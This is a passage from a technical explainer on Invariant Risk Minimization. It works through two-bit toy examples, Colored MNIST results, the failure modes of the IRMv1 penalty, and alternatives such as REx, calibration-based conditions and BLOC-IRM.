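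Every invariant predictor has a penalty of zero, but a penalty of zero does not prove invariance. If positive labels are more common than negative ones, a regression model that always outputs zero is wrong on average, but its penalty is zero because rescaling its output changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule out such cases. They left open whether a non-invariant predictor could do well on both terms, and later work found some that do.

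### The two-bit example

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) simplified the coloured-digit experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues used to test IRM into a toy problem that can be worked through by hand. The label $Y$ and the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the two label values are equally likely. $X_1$ represents a digit's shape and matches the label with the same probability in every environment. $X_2$ represents the digit's colour and matches the label with a probability that depends on the environment. Given the label, the two inputs are independent.

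In the main case, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees 90% of the time in the first training environment and 80% in the second. The loss is $\tfrac12(f - Y)^2$, for which the gradient in the penalty is

$$G^e = \mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY].$$

For the digit rule $f = 0.5\,X_1$, the first term is 0.25 because $X_1^2 = 1$. The average of $X_1 Y$ is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, so the second term is also 0.25. The gradient is therefore zero in both environments, and so is the penalty. The rule's loss is 0.375 in each environment, or 0.75 in total.

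No colour rule $f = c\,X_2$ with nonzero $c$ has a zero gradient in both environments. The average of $X_2 Y$ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so the gradients are $c^2 - 0.8c$ and $c^2 - 0.6c$. For nonzero $c$, the first is zero only at $c = 0.8$ and the second only at $c = 0.6$. At the compromise $c = 0.7$, the gradients are $-0.07$ and $+0.07$. The losses are 0.185 and 0.325, or 0.51 in total, well below the digit rule's 0.75.

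The digit rule therefore needs a large penalty weight to win. The colour rule pays $\lambda \times (0.0049 + 0.0049)$, and its advantage in loss is 0.24. Between these two rules, the digit wins only once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.24/0.0098$, or about 24.5. (If the loss lacked the factor of one half, the threshold would be about 12.2, so values of $\lambda$ from different implementations are not directly comparable.)

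A model can also mix the two inputs. ERM on the two environments gives roughly $0.29\,X_1 + 0.60\,X_2$, which always predicts according to the colour when the inputs disagree. The table adds this rule and the constant zero, and shows how each performs in a test environment where the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Total training loss | Gradients in the two environments | Sum of squared gradients | Test loss |
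|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,X_1$ (digit) | 0.750 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| $0.7\,X_2$ (colour) | 0.510 | −0.070 and +0.070 | 0.0098 | 1.305 |
| $0.29\,X_1 + 0.60\,X_2$ (ERM) | 0.436 | −0.042 and +0.042 | 0.0036 | 0.985 |
| 0 (constant) | 1.000 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The ERM rule beats the digit rule until $\lambda$ reaches about 87. Even above that, the best rule still gives colour a small weight, because near the digit rule such a weight lowers the loss in proportion to its size but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. For large $\lambda$, this weight is about $105/\lambda$, so IRMv1 reaches the pure digit rule only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weight is roughly 0.01, too small to change any prediction here.

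The penalties in this example are tiny compared with the differences in loss, even though the correlation between colour and label changes noticeably between the environments. This helps explain why people who use IRMv1 often set $\lambda$ in the thousands. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) studies a version that replaces the weight with a limit on the size of the gradient penalty and minimises the risk subject to that limit, though the user then has to choose the limit.

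### Estimating the penalty from small batches

The penalty is the square of an average gradient, and small batches of data give a biased estimate of it. If $g$ is the gradient on a random batch, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g),$$

so squaring the gradient from one batch overstates the penalty on average. For the digit rule in the two-bit example, the gradient on a single example is $-0.25$ when the digit agrees with the label and $+0.75$ when it doesn't. The average is zero, but the variance is 0.1875. With batches of 100, the squared gradient averages about 0.0019 even though the true penalty is zero. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the digit rule would pay about 19 in each environment, compared with a loss of 0.375.

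Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. Since the errors in the two batches are unrelated, the product averages to $(\mathbb{E}[g])^2$. But in the same example, the weighted product from a single pair of batches still has a standard deviation of about 19 around the true value of zero.

The whole procedure, including a change in $\lambda$ partway through, looks like this:

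```
for step = 1, 2, ..., T:
    lam = 1 if step <= warm_up else LAMBDA
    risk = 0
    penalty = 0

    for each training environment e:
        draw two independent batches A and B from e
        w = 1.0                              # dummy classifier
        loss_A = average loss of w * Phi(x) on A
        loss_B = average loss of w * Phi(x) on B
        g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
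        g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
        risk    = risk + (loss_A + loss_B) / 2
        penalty = penalty + g_A * g_B

    objective = risk + lam * penalty
    if lam > 1: objective = objective / lam
    update the parameters of Phi to lower the objective
```

The update needs the derivative of a derivative, because `g_A` and `g_B` are themselves gradients, but standard deep-learning software computes it automatically. Dividing by `lam` leaves the best model unchanged and keeps the steps from becoming too large when the weight jumps. Arjovsky and colleagues do the equivalent in their short example program by multiplying the loss by 0.00001 instead of the penalty by 100,000.

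For their coloured digits, they used all the data at every step, and most later work did the same. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tried batches of 1,000 images instead of the full 50,000. IRMv1's average accuracy across a range of test environments rose from 67.13% to 68.33%. They attribute this to the extra randomness, which helps training escape poor local solutions. The gain is small, but all seven IRM methods they compared improved.

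### Scheduling the penalty weight

In practice, $\lambda$ starts low and then jumps. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original coloured-digit runs lasted 501 steps. $\lambda$ was 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps, then switched to a value between 100 and 1,000,000, with both the switching point and the final value chosen at random. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the method, reports trouble getting stable training and concludes that the important thing is to begin with what is effectively ERM.

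The two-bit example suggests why. The constant rule $f = 0$ and the digit rule both have zero penalty. The rule $0.25\,X_1$ lies on the straight path between them, and both gradients there are $-0.0625$. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weighted penalty at that point is about 78, whereas moving from the constant to the digit rule lowers the total loss by only 0.25. The objective has a local minimum at about $0.0001\,X_1$, which is practically a constant. A new network whose outputs are close to zero could easily get stuck there. Starting with ERM moves the network away from zero before the heavy penalty begins.

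In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) measured how much IRMv1 benefits from initial ERM training on the coloured digits. With the penalty on from the start, IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 54.0%, barely better than guessing. After a period of ERM it reached 68.9%, and a network trained without colour reached 72.1%. These were the best results from a search over several penalty weights, and the ERM period had to be about the right length. Across the nine methods they tested, too much ERM training could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

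They also ran the opposite test, starting six methods, including IRMv1, from a network that had learned only the digit and applying the largest penalty weight in their search. The network still moved back towards using colour during training. They offer two possible explanations. The constraints may have spurious solutions of their own, or the penalties may be too weak to keep the network at the right solution, even with a weight that is too strong to use from the start of training.

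No standard schedule has emerged. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) used 400 steps of ERM in a 600-step run and tried penalty weights from 50 to 5,000. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tried 0 to 250 passes of ERM and weights from 10 to 100,000. It also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients when the penalty began, which improved the results.

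### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on two kinds of artificial data. The first was a larger version of the thermometer regression, with ten causes and ten effects of the outcome. In some of its eight variants, a hidden variable influenced the causes, the outcome and the effects. In others, the model received only scrambled mixtures of the inputs, so no single input was a cause. Each run had three training environments with 1,000 samples each.

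Arjovsky and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones and reported that IRM came closest in all eight variants. In most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. ICP tended to reject most of the inputs, so it rarely relied on effects but also missed many of the causes. They chose $\lambda$ using one of the three training environments, so the choice did not depend on unseen conditions. However, the data followed the linear form that they assumed when deriving the penalty.

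The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became the standard test for methods of this kind. The task is to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues built each environment in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for a small digit and 1 for a large one.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25% to get the final label. Even a perfect reader of digits is then right only 75% of the time.
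3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, then swap it with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

These are the same probabilities as in the main case of the two-bit example. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test environment. The models were small fully connected networks, and the results are averages over ten runs.

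| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test, so the ERM model relied mostly, but not entirely, on colour. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but nearly 50 points higher at test. The IRM model scored about four points higher in training than at test, compared with half a point for the greyscale model, which suggests that IRM still used colour a little. IRM's test accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points compared with 0.4 for the greyscale model.

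Arjovsky and colleagues checked for invariance more directly by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the model's output. For an invariant model, the three curves would coincide. The IRM model's curves were closer together than the ERM model's, but they separated at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few examples at those values to estimate the differences well.

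Colored MNIST is in some respects a favourable test for IRM. The unstable feature is easy to see, its strength differs between the training environments by design, and nothing else changes. Matching the distribution of features separately for each label kept the thermometer and dropped the cause in the regression, but it does no harm in Colored MNIST because the proportions of digits and labels are the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could in principle do as well as IRM here. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over ERM, but not over every alternative.

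### How the settings were chosen

The 66.9% also depends on accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not have. Kamath and colleagues explain that Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM networks with many random settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. The result shows that IRMv1 can train a network to use the digit under some setting, but not that anyone could have identified that setting without looking at the test environment.

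To remove this advantage, Kamath and colleagues drew 100 random settings for each method and compared the whole range of results, using squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task, so careful selection does not account for all of its success. But when they fixed $\lambda$ at a large value and picked the IRMv1 model with the best training objective, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

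Later papers continued this practice. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou also chose their settings by test performance, which they say is hard to avoid with such a small dataset. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* selected models on validation data with the same distribution as the test environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using a validation set from the test environment as standard for Colored MNIST, and adds that it and earlier studies even used test performance to decide which ranges of settings to search.

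Held-out data from the training environments is unsuitable for choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy. In those environments, a model that predicts from the colour is right 85% of the time, while one that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. Tuning for accuracy would therefore push $\lambda$ close to zero, which turns IRMv1 back into ERM.

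## Why can the practical training objective keep a spurious feature?

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling all of a model's outputs would lower the risk in any environment. True invariance also requires that raising some outputs and lowering others would not lower the risk in any environment. Kamath and colleagues found that this difference matters even with two binary inputs. In their example, the practical version of IRM relies on the colour more than ERM does.

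### A rule that passes the gradient test

The example is the two-bit set-up with new error rates. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is now more accurate as well as stable. The true invariant predictor is $0.8\,X_1$.

Take a rule $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Let $a$ be the average of $X_1Y$, which is 0.8, and $b$ the average of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. With squared loss, the gradient in the penalty is

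$$G = w_1^2 + w_2^2 - a\,w_1 + b\,w_2\,(2a\,w_1 - 1).$$

Plotted against $b$, this is a straight line. A line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so $w_2(2a\,w_1 - 1)$ must be zero. One way to achieve that is $w_2 = 0$, which leads to the constant zero and the digit rule. The other is $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, and the remaining terms then require

$$w_2^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2},$$

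or $w_2 = \pm 0.331$. (Kamath and colleagues credit this solution to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.) With the plus sign, the output is 0.9557 when the digit and the colour both indicate $+1$, and 0.2943 when the digit indicates $+1$ and the colour $-1$. The two opposite inputs give the same outputs with a minus sign.

| | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples with output ±0.9557 | 74% | 70% |
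| Average label at output 0.9557 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Average label at output 0.2943 | 0.385 | 0.500 |
| Part of the gradient from outputs ±0.9557 | +0.0069 | +0.0182 |
| Part of the gradient from outputs ±0.2943 | −0.0069 | −0.0182 |

In both environments, the higher output is too high and the lower one is too low. The two errors cancel in the gradient, so the rule passes the test. But the rule is not invariant, because the average label at a given output differs between the environments.

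Among the rules that pass, the method picks the one with the lowest training loss. IRMv1 approaches that rule as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

| Rule | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True IRM: $0.8\,X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM: $0.69\,X_1 + 0.25\,X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Scalar test: $0.625\,X_1 + 0.331\,X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
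| Constant zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the outputs they list for it give 0.30, which leaves the order of the rules unchanged.) Raising $\lambda$ makes the problem worse here by increasing the weight on colour from 0.25 at $\lambda = 0$, which is ERM, towards 0.331.

More training environments of the same kind do not help, because the gradient of this rule is zero for every value of $b$. They can only change which of the passing rules has the lowest training loss. The colour-using rule has a lower loss than the digit rule, $0.8\,X_1$, in any environment where the colour is wrong less than about 28.8% of the time. Its loss is linear in that error rate, so the comparison depends on the average error rate over the training environments. The digit rule has the lowest loss if the average is between 29% and 71%. Above that, the mirror-image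 rule with a negative weight on colour has the lowest loss.

The original Colored MNIST experiment could not have revealed this fault. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, meaning the digit gives the wrong label less than 14.6% of the time, and Arjovsky and colleagues set that rate at 25%. With logistic loss, the same kind of failure appears when the rate is below 7.7%.

The damage is also limited to the rules' confidence. All the non-constant rules in the table follow the digit whenever the digit and colour point to different labels, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, even after the colour reverses. The incorrect confidence matters to anyone who uses the outputs as probabilities, and it could cause wrong answers on real images, where some digits are hard to read.

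### What real networks did

Kamath and colleagues then repeated their squared-loss comparison of networks on Colored MNIST with these error rates. IRMv1 lost the advantage it had shown on the original task, and its test losses were about the same as ERM's. For both methods, the model with the best training objective did about as well as always predicting zero. IRMv1 did not do worse than ERM, although the theory predicts that its exact solutions would. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the greyscale digit and the colour in separate branches, especially when the roles were swapped and colour was the stable feature. The failure was harder to see with logistic loss.

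Zhang and colleagues repeated the task and found a larger difference. ERM averaged 83.1% accuracy and IRMv1 76.9%. The gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy was 13.8 points for ERM and 27.7 for IRMv1. The two-bit argument alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy, since it predicts equal accuracy. Imperfect reading of the digits or trouble in training must have contributed.

### Stricter tests

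Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain why the scalar test is so weak. For the usual losses, a predictor is invariant if, in every environment $e$ and at every output $o$,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X) = o] = \sigma(o),$$

where $\sigma(o)$ is just $o$ for squared loss and an S-shaped function of $o$ for cross-entropy. The right-hand side is the same in all environments, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. The scalar test keeps only an average over outputs, $\mathbb{E}_e[f\,Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[f\,\sigma(f)]$. Here the right-hand side depends on the environment, and nothing forces the environments to agree. Huh and Baidya also tried requiring only that the gradients be equal across environments, rather than zero. A non-invariant solution still had a lower training loss than the right one.

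The full condition says that the model is calibrated in each environment separately: among examples to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% have the label in question. This suggests a direct repair, which is to penalise miscalibration at each level of output:

$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X)] - \sigma(f(X))\big)^2\Big]$$

For the rule that passes the scalar test, the terms are 0.002 and 0.013, but for $0.8\,X_1$ they are zero in both environments. The inner average is hard to estimate because it requires enough examples from every environment at every output level.

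Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops the gradient altogether and penalises differences in risk:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

REx works in the two-bit case. The digit rule has a loss of 0.18 in every environment, while the rule that wrongly passed the scalar test has losses of 0.151 and 0.167. The digit rule has the lower REx objective of the two once $\lambda$ exceeds about 600. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes REx as more stable in practice than gradient penalties, but notes that it constrains only the risks.

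That limitation matters in the thermometer regression, where the causal rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20 in the two environments. The only linear rule with equal risks is $\hat Y = X_2$, whose risk is 1 in both. With a large enough penalty, REx therefore chooses the thermometer reading, which IRM was designed to drop.

Huh and Baidya propose a reciprocal condition. Instead of fixing the average label at each output, they fix the average output for each label:

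$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[f(X) \mid Y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X) \mid Y] \quad \text{for every pair of environments}$$

The practical version requires only that $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$ be the same in every environment. For a linear rule in the two-bit case, that quantity is $a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$. Since $b$ differs between environments and $a$ does not, $w_2$ must be zero. The constraint is linear, so a linear model with squared loss has a single optimum and the starting point does not matter. Huh and Baidya proved that, for linear predictors, the condition removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways.

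The drawback is a stronger assumption about the data. The frequency of the labels and the distribution of the stable features must not change between environments. The thermometer regression violates this assumption, and there only the constant zero predictor satisfies the practical condition. The following comparison, worked out by hand for both examples, assumes that each method imposes its condition exactly and then minimises the training loss.

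| Condition | Two-bit case | Thermometer regression |
|---|---|---|
| Zero scalar gradient (IRMv1 at very large $\lambda$) | $0.625\,X_1 + 0.331\,X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| Equal risks (REx) | $0.8\,X_1$ | $X_2$ |
| Equal $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$ (Huh and Baidya) | $0.8\,X_1$ | 0 |
| Calibration in every environment | $0.8\,X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| Correct answer | $0.8\,X_1$ | $X_1$ |

Calibration is the only condition that gives the right answer in both columns, because it is the definition of invariance in another form. It is also the hardest condition to estimate.

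Huh and Baidya's experiments support their condition, but the evidence is in the test loss rather than the accuracy. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour is wrong 0% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. The best version of their method reached a test accuracy of 90%, against 91% for IRMv1 with the same improved optimiser. Its test loss was 0.29, against 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.24 for a model trained on data with uninformative colours. The scalar test in IRMv1 thus seems to distort the model's confidence without reducing its accuracy, as the two-bit case predicts.

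Total-variation IRM, which Lai and Wang proposed in 2024, changes the penalty in another way. Total variation measures how much a function changes overall, and image processing uses it to remove noise without blurring edges. As *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) presents it, the objective is

$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w \circ \Phi)\big] + \lambda\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2,$$

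where the classifier $w$ varies with the environment. The main difference from IRMv1 is that the penalty averages the absolute gradient and then squares it, instead of averaging the squares. The motivation is that this preserves sharp features better. A second form takes the maximum of the penalty over possible environments, for data without environment labels. Neither form removes the fault in the two-bit case if the classifier is still a single number fixed at 1. The colour-using rule has a gradient of exactly zero in each environment, and the absolute value of zero is zero.

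### Finite samples

The results so far assume exact averages, but a real training set gives only estimates, and an exact invariance requirement fails when these are slightly off. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With exact averages, both true IRM and the scalar version found the digit rule. When they changed the digit error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and moved the colour error rates by half a percentage point or less, the scalar version returned the constant zero.

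The best weight on the digit is now 0.51 in one environment, 0.49 in another and 0.498 in the third, so no single weight is optimal in all of them. Adding colour gives a second weight to adjust, but there are three equations to satisfy. Predicting zero everywhere still satisfies all three. Sampling can easily shift the digit's error rate by half a percentage point, which is its standard error in a sample of 7,500 examples.

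IRMv1 tolerates small violations, so it fails only when $\lambda$ is too large. In this example, the digit rule violates the test by 0.005, 0.005 and 0.001. Its total loss is about 0.37 lower than the constant's, but once $\lambda$ passes roughly 7,400, the constant has the lower penalised objective. Kamath and colleagues found such a switch in their calculations. As $\lambda$ rose, the solutions for the exact and the perturbed rates stayed close together until the perturbed one dropped abruptly to zero. People often use penalty weights above 7,400 on Colored MNIST, although those experiments have larger samples and usually two environments.

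The natural repair is to allow a tolerance that shrinks as the sample grows. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* does this for the scalar test and bounds how many examples it needs, but the scalar test can still accept a colour-using rule. For true invariance, Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le \min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) + \varepsilon$$

in every environment, with no restriction on $\bar w$. They left open how to put this into practice.

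Other penalties have similar trouble with small samples. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, compared a range of objectives on artificial data with separate stable and shortcut features. With 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged the stable features at lower strengths than they did with 8,192. For a penalty that matches each feature's average across environments, this happens because the stable feature's sample averages differ by chance, even though its true average is the same everywhere. At $\lambda = 100$, penalising these chance differences added 2.86 to the pressure against the stable feature in the small samples and 0.05 in the large ones. Ordinary weight decay contributed 0.2.

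### Networks that fit every training example

A large enough network can reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. With squared loss, each example contributes $(f - Y)f$ to the gradient. If $f = Y$ on all the training data, every contribution is zero, so the penalty is zero too, whatever features the network uses.

With logistic loss, the penalty never quite reaches zero, but it gets close very quickly as the scores grow. A correctly classified example with a score of $m$ contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the gradient. The squared gradient multiplied by $\lambda = 10{,}000$ is about 11 if all the scores are 5, and about 0.002 if they are all 10. A network can therefore almost remove the penalty by becoming more confident about labels it has memorised.

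*Malign Overfitting* (2022) makes this precise for linear models on linearly separable data. The IRMv1 penalty approaches zero as the margin (the distance between the examples and the decision boundary) goes to infinity, so IRMv1 favours large-margin solutions, which the theory predicts are not robust. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a related problem that does not depend on memorising a sample. They constructed a predictor that matches the invariant one on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training distribution and matches ERM on the rest. Its penalty is almost zero, but it does much worse than chance when the spurious correlation reverses, because most of the test data then falls in the region where it behaves like ERM.

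The stricter tests do not solve this problem. A network that reproduces every training label of $+1$ or $-1$ has zero risk and perfect calibration in every environment, and its average output for each label is the same across environments. It therefore satisfies REx, the reciprocal condition and the calibration condition on the training data, no matter what it predicts on new examples.

Two repairs limit what the network can do with its extra capacity. Bayesian IRM replaces the single best classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, which stays broad when the data leaves the answer uncertain. Its penalty compares a distribution $q$ learned from all the data with a distribution $q^e$ learned from one environment:

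$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q^e}\big[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\big]$$

If knowing the environment gives no advantage, the difference is zero. Sparse IRM instead keeps the IRM objective but multiplies the network's weights by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. The constraint $\|m\|_0 \le K$ keeps at most $K$ weights in use.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on Colored MNIST while widening the hidden layers beyond the usual 390 units. Nearly every IRM method lost accuracy as the network grew. From 800 units upwards, the Bayesian and sparse versions held up best, along with Zhang and colleagues' own method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty beyond the observed environments to imitate more varied ones. It reports improvements on small artificial problems and with large networks. These results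 are evidence of better resistance to overfitting, but they do not guarantee that a network that fits all its training data is invariant.

### An objective that is hard to minimise

Even with exact averages and a small model, training can miss the best solution. Suppose a two-bit model in the original set-up uses only colour, with weight $c$. The average squared gradient is

$$c^2\big[(c - 0.7)^2 + 0.01\big].$$

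The penalty has a local minimum of about 0.0048 at $c = 0.69$, where the model relies heavily on colour, the spurious feature. Reducing the weight from there first increases the penalty, to more than three times as much at $c = 0.36$, before it falls to zero.

Wang and colleagues analyse this shape by expanding each objective around the point where the model ignores a feature. They write the feature's influence as a product of two weights, one in the representation and one in the classifier. The benefit of using a predictive feature grows with the second power of these weights and the IRMv1 penalty with the fourth, so when the weights are small enough, the benefit exceeds the penalty and the model uses the feature unless weight decay outweighs the benefit. The same is true of the REx penalty if a constant predictor has equal risk in all environments.

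Further from zero, the next term in the IRMv1 penalty is negative, and Wang and colleagues predicted that reliance on a shortcut would not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and might drop suddenly. Experiments with simple models matched the prediction, and the qualitative differences between objectives also appeared in networks with up to three hidden layers. The changes happened at different values of $\lambda$ in those networks, so a value tuned on one network is a poor guide to another.

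Huh and Baidya study a regression with one stable and one spurious feature, in which four separate points satisfy the scalar test: the correct rule, the constant zero and two non-invariant rules. With a penalty weight of 50,000, the result of gradient descent depended on the starting point, and most runs did not reach the correct rule. On the original Colored MNIST task, IRMv1 often ended at the constant zero even when the penalty began late in training.

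They had more success with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for problems with constraints. If $g$ is the list of gradients that should be zero, the method minimises

$$R(f) + \mu\,\|g\|^2 + \kappa \cdot g,$$

where $R$ is the average training risk and $\kappa$ is a list of multipliers. The multipliers start at zero and grow for as long as the gradients stay away from zero, so $\mu$ can remain around 10 instead of rising into the thousands. In one comparison with fixed settings, IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST went from 23% to 66%. Some of the poor results attributed to IRMv1 may therefore come from the way people optimise it. The method cannot repair the scalar test itself, since it enforces the same condition more accurately.

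Third, the training signal may fade. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) measured the gradient in the IRM penalty on a variant of Colored MNIST where IRM failed, and found that it fell quickly to zero as $\lambda$ increased, leaving too little to change the representation. Larger batches reduced the noise but did not strengthen the signal. They generally improved stability and performance, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that batches of 1,000 beat the full dataset. However, the comparison used a fixed number of steps, so the models with larger batches saw more data.

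### Games and bi-level training

Other repairs return to the original two-level problem that IRMv1 simplified. IRM games, which Ahuja and colleagues introduced in 2020, give each of the $N$ environments its own classifier $w^e$ and predict with the average:

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e w^e, \qquad w^e \in \arg\min_{w^e} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ with the other classifiers fixed}$$

Each classifier can move the average in any direction. If no classifier can be changed to lower the risk in its own environment, the average must be optimal in every environment, as true IRM requires. But the final model is an ensemble of environment-specific classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that training it this way produces an invariant predictor in practice. In their full-batch experiments, the ensemble's accuracy varied by 8.8 points across test environments, compared with 3.4 points for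 IRMv1. It was more accurate than IRMv1 in the usual test environment, where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, but less accurate in those where the colour is wrong less than 40% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, BLOC-IRM, trains a classifier for each environment, averages them into a single $w^*$, and then updates the representation to make that average work everywhere:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[R^e(w^* \circ \Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(w^* \circ \Phi)\big\|^2\Big], \qquad w^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e w^e, \qquad w^e \in \arg\min_{w} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

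In practice, each classifier takes one gradient step from the shared average before the next averaging. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as taking one step on the average loss, as in ERM. The penalty must then be responsible for much of any invariance the classifier learns. The experiments are consistent with this: replacing the penalty with the IRMv1 penalty lowered average accuracy on Colored MNIST from 69.5% to 67.1%, and replacing it with the REx penalty lowered it to 62.7%.

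The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for the methods in this section, averaged over 19 test environments in which the colour is wrong between 5% and 95% of the time. All the models trained on small batches, except possibly ERM and the greyscale model, whose batch sizes are less clear.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 points |
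| IRMv1 | 68.3% | 2.0 points |
| IRM games | 67.7% | 1.7 points |
| REx | 68.4% | 1.7 points |
| Bayesian IRM | 68.7% | 1.4 points |
| Sparse IRM | 68.8% | 1.7 points |
| BLOC-IRM | 69.5% | 1.0 points |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.4% | 0.3 points |

The repairs add at most about one point to IRMv1, and all of them remain well below the greyscale model. But the two-bit fault does not arise in this original task, so the task is a poor test of whether a method repairs it. In the rerun with a 10% digit error, BLOC-IRM had an average accuracy of 84.2%, about one point above ERM and seven above IRMv1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over ERM is small, and they attribute the improvement over IRMv1 to a penalty that does not assume a linear classifier. If the classifier is a single linear layer, the original fault remains possible in principle, because Kamath and colleagues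 proved that linear classifiers of any size admit the same predictors as the scalar test.

### When exact invariance chooses the wrong rule

Kamath and colleagues describe one problem that even a perfect implementation of IRM would have. In another of their examples, two inputs each take the value $-1$, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3\,X_1$ given only the first input and $0.3\,X_2$ given only the second. Both rules are invariant, but a rule that combines the inputs is not, because their joint relationship with the label changes between environments.

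IRM must select one of the two rules, and it selects the one with the lower training loss. $X_1$ is nonzero in two thirds of the examples in every environment, so its rule always has a loss of 0.47. $X_2$ is nonzero in nearly all the examples in some environments and almost none in others, so the loss of its rule ranges from 0.455 to 0.5. If $X_2$ is often nonzero in all the training environments, IRM selects $0.3\,X_2$. In an environment where $X_2$ is nearly always zero, that rule is no better than a constant prediction.

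Requiring the outputs and labels to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select $0.3\,X_1$, but no predictor can meet this requirement when label frequencies differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the environments where the model will be used.

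## How many environments are needed, and under what assumptions?

Even a perfect solution to the IRM problem is invariant only across the training environments. With a single environment, the invariance condition has no effect and IRM reduces to ERM, as *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out. Each additional environment can rule out some predictors that rely on unstable features, and several researchers have tried to prove how many environments are needed to rule out all such predictors. Their answers range from two to more than the number of inputs, depending on their assumptions about the data.

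### A guarantee for linear data

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for data that follows these equations in every environment $e$:

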